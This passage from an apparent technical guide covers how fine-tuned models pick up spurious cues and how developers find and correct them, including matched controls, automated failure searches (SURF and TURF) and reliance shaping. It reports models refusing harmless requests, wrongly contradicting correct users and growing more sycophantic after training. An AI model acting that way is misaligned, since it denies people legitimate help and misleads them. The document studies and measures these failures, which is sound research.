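These results do not show that fine-tuning caused the problem, because the base model may already have tended to choose long answers, or the conflicting items may be harder. The developer therefore runs the same tests on the base model and on a *matched control*. The control is a copy of the base model fine-tuned with the same settings and number of examples, but in its training data long and short answers are equally likely to be correct.

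| Model | Accuracy, agreeing items | Accuracy, conflicting items | Gap | Flip rate, padding | Flip rate, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 76% | 8 points | 11% | 9% |
| Matched control | 92% | 86% | 6 points | 7% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 97% | 58% | 39 points | 25% | 7% |

The control's 6-point gap suggests that the conflicting items are slightly harder or that a little of the base model's preference remains. The other 33 points come from the link between length and correctness in the training data. Without the control, the developer could not have known whether any fine-tuning on support answers would have this effect.

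A single run of each model is not enough, because chance differences between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with three random seeds and found that the results differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or method. This overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. They estimated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. A 33-point difference would need far fewer. Some behaviour was also much more stable across seeds, as all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended.

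Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows only the variation that comes from fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with seven pretraining seeds and fourteen fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. A company that uses one base model can ignore this variation, but a researcher drawing general conclusions about a training method should test it on several base models.

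### Finding cues nobody listed

The tests so far cover only cues the developer thought of. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tools for finding others. SURF searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, and TURF traces the misbehaviour back to the training data. The title refers to the separate chunks of data that developers combine in fine-tuning, each with its own incidental patterns.

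SURF needs a written description of the failure, such as "contradicts a user who is right", but not of the cue that causes it. The search works as follows:

1. It draws up to five attributes from a large list, for example "asks for a yes or no answer" and "contains technical content". A language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
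3. SURF keeps the worst cases found so far and gives more weight to the attributes that appear in them. The next round draws from these weights.

The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues ran about 15 searches in parallel, because different searches tend to settle on different kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of the 75 final results that were real failures.

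| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Ignoring the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
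| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. A value of 100 per cent means that every prompt the search ended with produced the failure. The failures were not limited to one exact wording, since the average failure rate dropped only slightly when the researchers reworded the prompts.

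When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It rejected a similar sum in all 20 trials when the question began "Is it correct that" and in none of 20 when it began "Is it true that". The model could do the arithmetic, but whether it contradicted the user depended on the question's wording.

TURF needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. A language model first describes every training prompt and response with ten short attributes each. Given a bad response, TURF identifies which of its attributes make it bad, finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, and counts the attributes of the prompts paired with them. The likely trigger is the attribute of the original prompt that appears most often in that count.

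Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a request merely used formal language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of them are in one coding dataset.

A match like this is only a correlation, so the researchers tested another case by retraining. Tülu 3 had learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently from about 250 training examples that correctly rejected false claims in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing these examples or adding questions about true inventions reduced the false denials, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims.

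For the support classifier, the developer could describe the failure as "accepts an answer that does not solve the problem". Suppose the search keeps finding wrong answers with numbered steps, and most answers with numbered steps in the training data came from one expert team. The developer then adds numbered steps to the list and gives them their own conflict test.

Neither tool guarantees a complete list. SURF can combine only the attributes it starts with, and the study covered only single replies. TURF searched only the supervised fine-tuning data, but later reinforcement learning strengthened some of the behaviours and weakened others. Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models, so a developer should test the model with the instructions it will be given in use.

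### Choosing a checkpoint

The developer repeats the tests at several checkpoints. These are the averages over five seeds:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy, agreeing items | Accuracy, conflicting items | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 88.1% | 90% | 71% | 7 points |
| 2 | 0.23 | 92.3% | 95% | 68% | 11 points |
| 4 | 0.20 | 93.1% | 97% | 58% | 18 points |
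| 8 | 0.24 | 92.5% | 97% | 52% | 18 points |

Up to epoch 4, the model relies more and more on length. Between epochs 4 and 8, conflict accuracy falls further but the excess flip rate does not change, so the later decline probably has another cause, such as memorised exceptions. The developer should check whether the matched control's flip rate also rose over the same epochs. If it did, the extra training itself would be making the model more sensitive to length.

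Validation loss and held-out accuracy are both best at epoch 4, because 90 per cent of the validation answers fit the length rule. The best checkpoint depends on the answers the model will judge. If half of them will contradict the rule, epoch 2 is best, with an average accuracy of 81.5 per cent. If errors on answers that contradict the rule are especially serious, epoch 1 is better.

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can also be too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes 11 runs in which models learned to carry out tasks by copying a stronger model. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of them, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later.

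Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained models with seven methods on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose the settings and the epoch by either average or worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the selected models' worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 percentage points, depending on the method.

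Group labels were more valuable for selecting a model than for training it. Standard training, which ignores the labels, reached 73.5 per cent when the researchers used the labels to select the model. The best method that trained with the labels reached only 68.4 per cent when the researchers selected the model by average accuracy. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples should therefore put them in the validation set.

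If no labels are available, a model can infer the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a method that does this and uses accuracy on the worst inferred group to decide when to stop training. Errors in the inferred groups can make the selection worse, although on one dataset the method still reached 93.7 per cent when some of the groups were wrong.

### Keeping a separate final test

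Once the developer has used a conflict test to choose a checkpoint, that checkpoint's score on the test is too optimistic to report as the final result. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true conflict accuracy of 70 per cent, and the test has 200 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 76 per cent on average. Checkpoints from the same run make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

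The same applies if the developer uses the test to choose the learning rate or decide which examples to add. To avoid this, the developer splits the conflict items into two halves before training, uses one half to make these choices, and leaves the other unused until the choices are final. All versions of a question should be in the same half. The unused half should also include cues that were not used to select the checkpoint, because a checkpoint chosen because it ignores length may rely on numbered steps instead. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also fixes each checkpoint choice before evaluating it on separate data.

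### Early stopping or better data

Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a good selection test. It can preserve most of the learning when the harm comes late, as in several of the insecure-code runs. But it can only choose among the models the run produced. The support classifier's best conflict accuracy was 71 per cent, so early stopping could not have reached the matched control's 86 per cent. If a model learns the shortcut first and the core feature later, stopping early can select the worst checkpoint.

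For the support classifier, changing the data is the better option. The developer can add short correct answers and long incorrect ones, or remove examples until length no longer predicts correctness. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to write such examples for a reward model. A tool proposes superficial features that the model may favour, and a rewriting step adds them to the worse answer in each pair. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to prefer the better answer despite those features.

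The developer can also add ties, which are pairs of answers marked as equally good. In an experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), ties raised accuracy from 71.0 to 81.1 per cent on data where the shortcut was uninformative. They lowered in-distribution accuracy from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent, because the shortcut had been useful there. Models that continued training with ties ended up the same as models trained with them from scratch. However, the training problem in that experiment has only one best solution. A large network might keep some of the old shortcut if it continues training, so the developer should test both continued training and training from scratch.

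Better data can overcorrect the model, as it did with the reward models that came to penalise length. The model may also switch to another cue that the new examples do not contradict.

### Changing the loss

Another approach keeps the examples but changes what training rewards. Group DRO and the margin-control losses do this for labelled data, but their benefit depends on limiting memorisation or on a core feature that predicts the label well. For reinforcement learning, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes equalising the average reward across pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details. The researchers collected about 2,500 pairs and labelled each one by whether those details should affect the answer. These labels are essential because details such as a patient's age can be medically relevant. The method cannot help with a cue unless someone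 has written pairs for it.

### Reliance shaping

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalise a model directly for using a known cue. At a chosen layer, the model represents each input as a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compare inputs with and without the cue to find the direction *v* in which *z* moves when the cue is present. In the simplest version, training then minimises:

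task loss + λ × average of (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*)²

Here *s* is the model's score for an answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is how quickly the score changes as *z* moves along *v*. If the support classifier's score for "correct" rises by 0.8 per unit and padding moves *z* by 2 units, padding raises the score by 1.6. The penalty pushes the 0.8 towards zero, so the model can still represent length but its score depends less on it.

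This *reliance shaping* can work even when the training data contain no counterexamples. In a version of Waterbirds where every training bird had the matching background, worst-group accuracy was 51.6 per cent with standard training and between 93 and 97.7 per cent with different forms of the penalty. The researchers found the direction using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and did not need to know which were waterbirds.

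The method depends heavily on how often that direction is updated and how it is estimated. When the researchers kept it fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. When they recalculated it every 50 steps during training, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85 to 95 per cent. In a network with frozen lower layers, the difference between average representations gave about 90 per cent, while the direction from a classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80 per cent.

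Fel and colleagues also tried to find the cues automatically. They trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays, using data where every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. They then used a language model to pick out features of the network's internal activity that looked irrelevant to the diagnosis. In several settings, penalising these features worked at least as well as training on balanced data. However, balanced training reached only 56.0 per cent in the worst group, compared with 33.3 per cent for standard training. Each group had 25 test patients, so one patient changes the result by four points.

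The most useful result for language models is about sycophancy, measured by how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. One stage of training made the OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, although a judge model flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the training examples. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. One form of reliance shaping kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while preserving most of the gains in ability, and it also worked in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Other forms of reliance shaping had worked on images but did not work for sycophancy.

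The method requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, which rules out many commercial fine-tuning services. For the support classifier, the developer could use the padded and unpadded answers to find the direction for length, as long as none of them appears in the final test. The penalty would not affect reliance on numbered steps until the developer had found that cue too.
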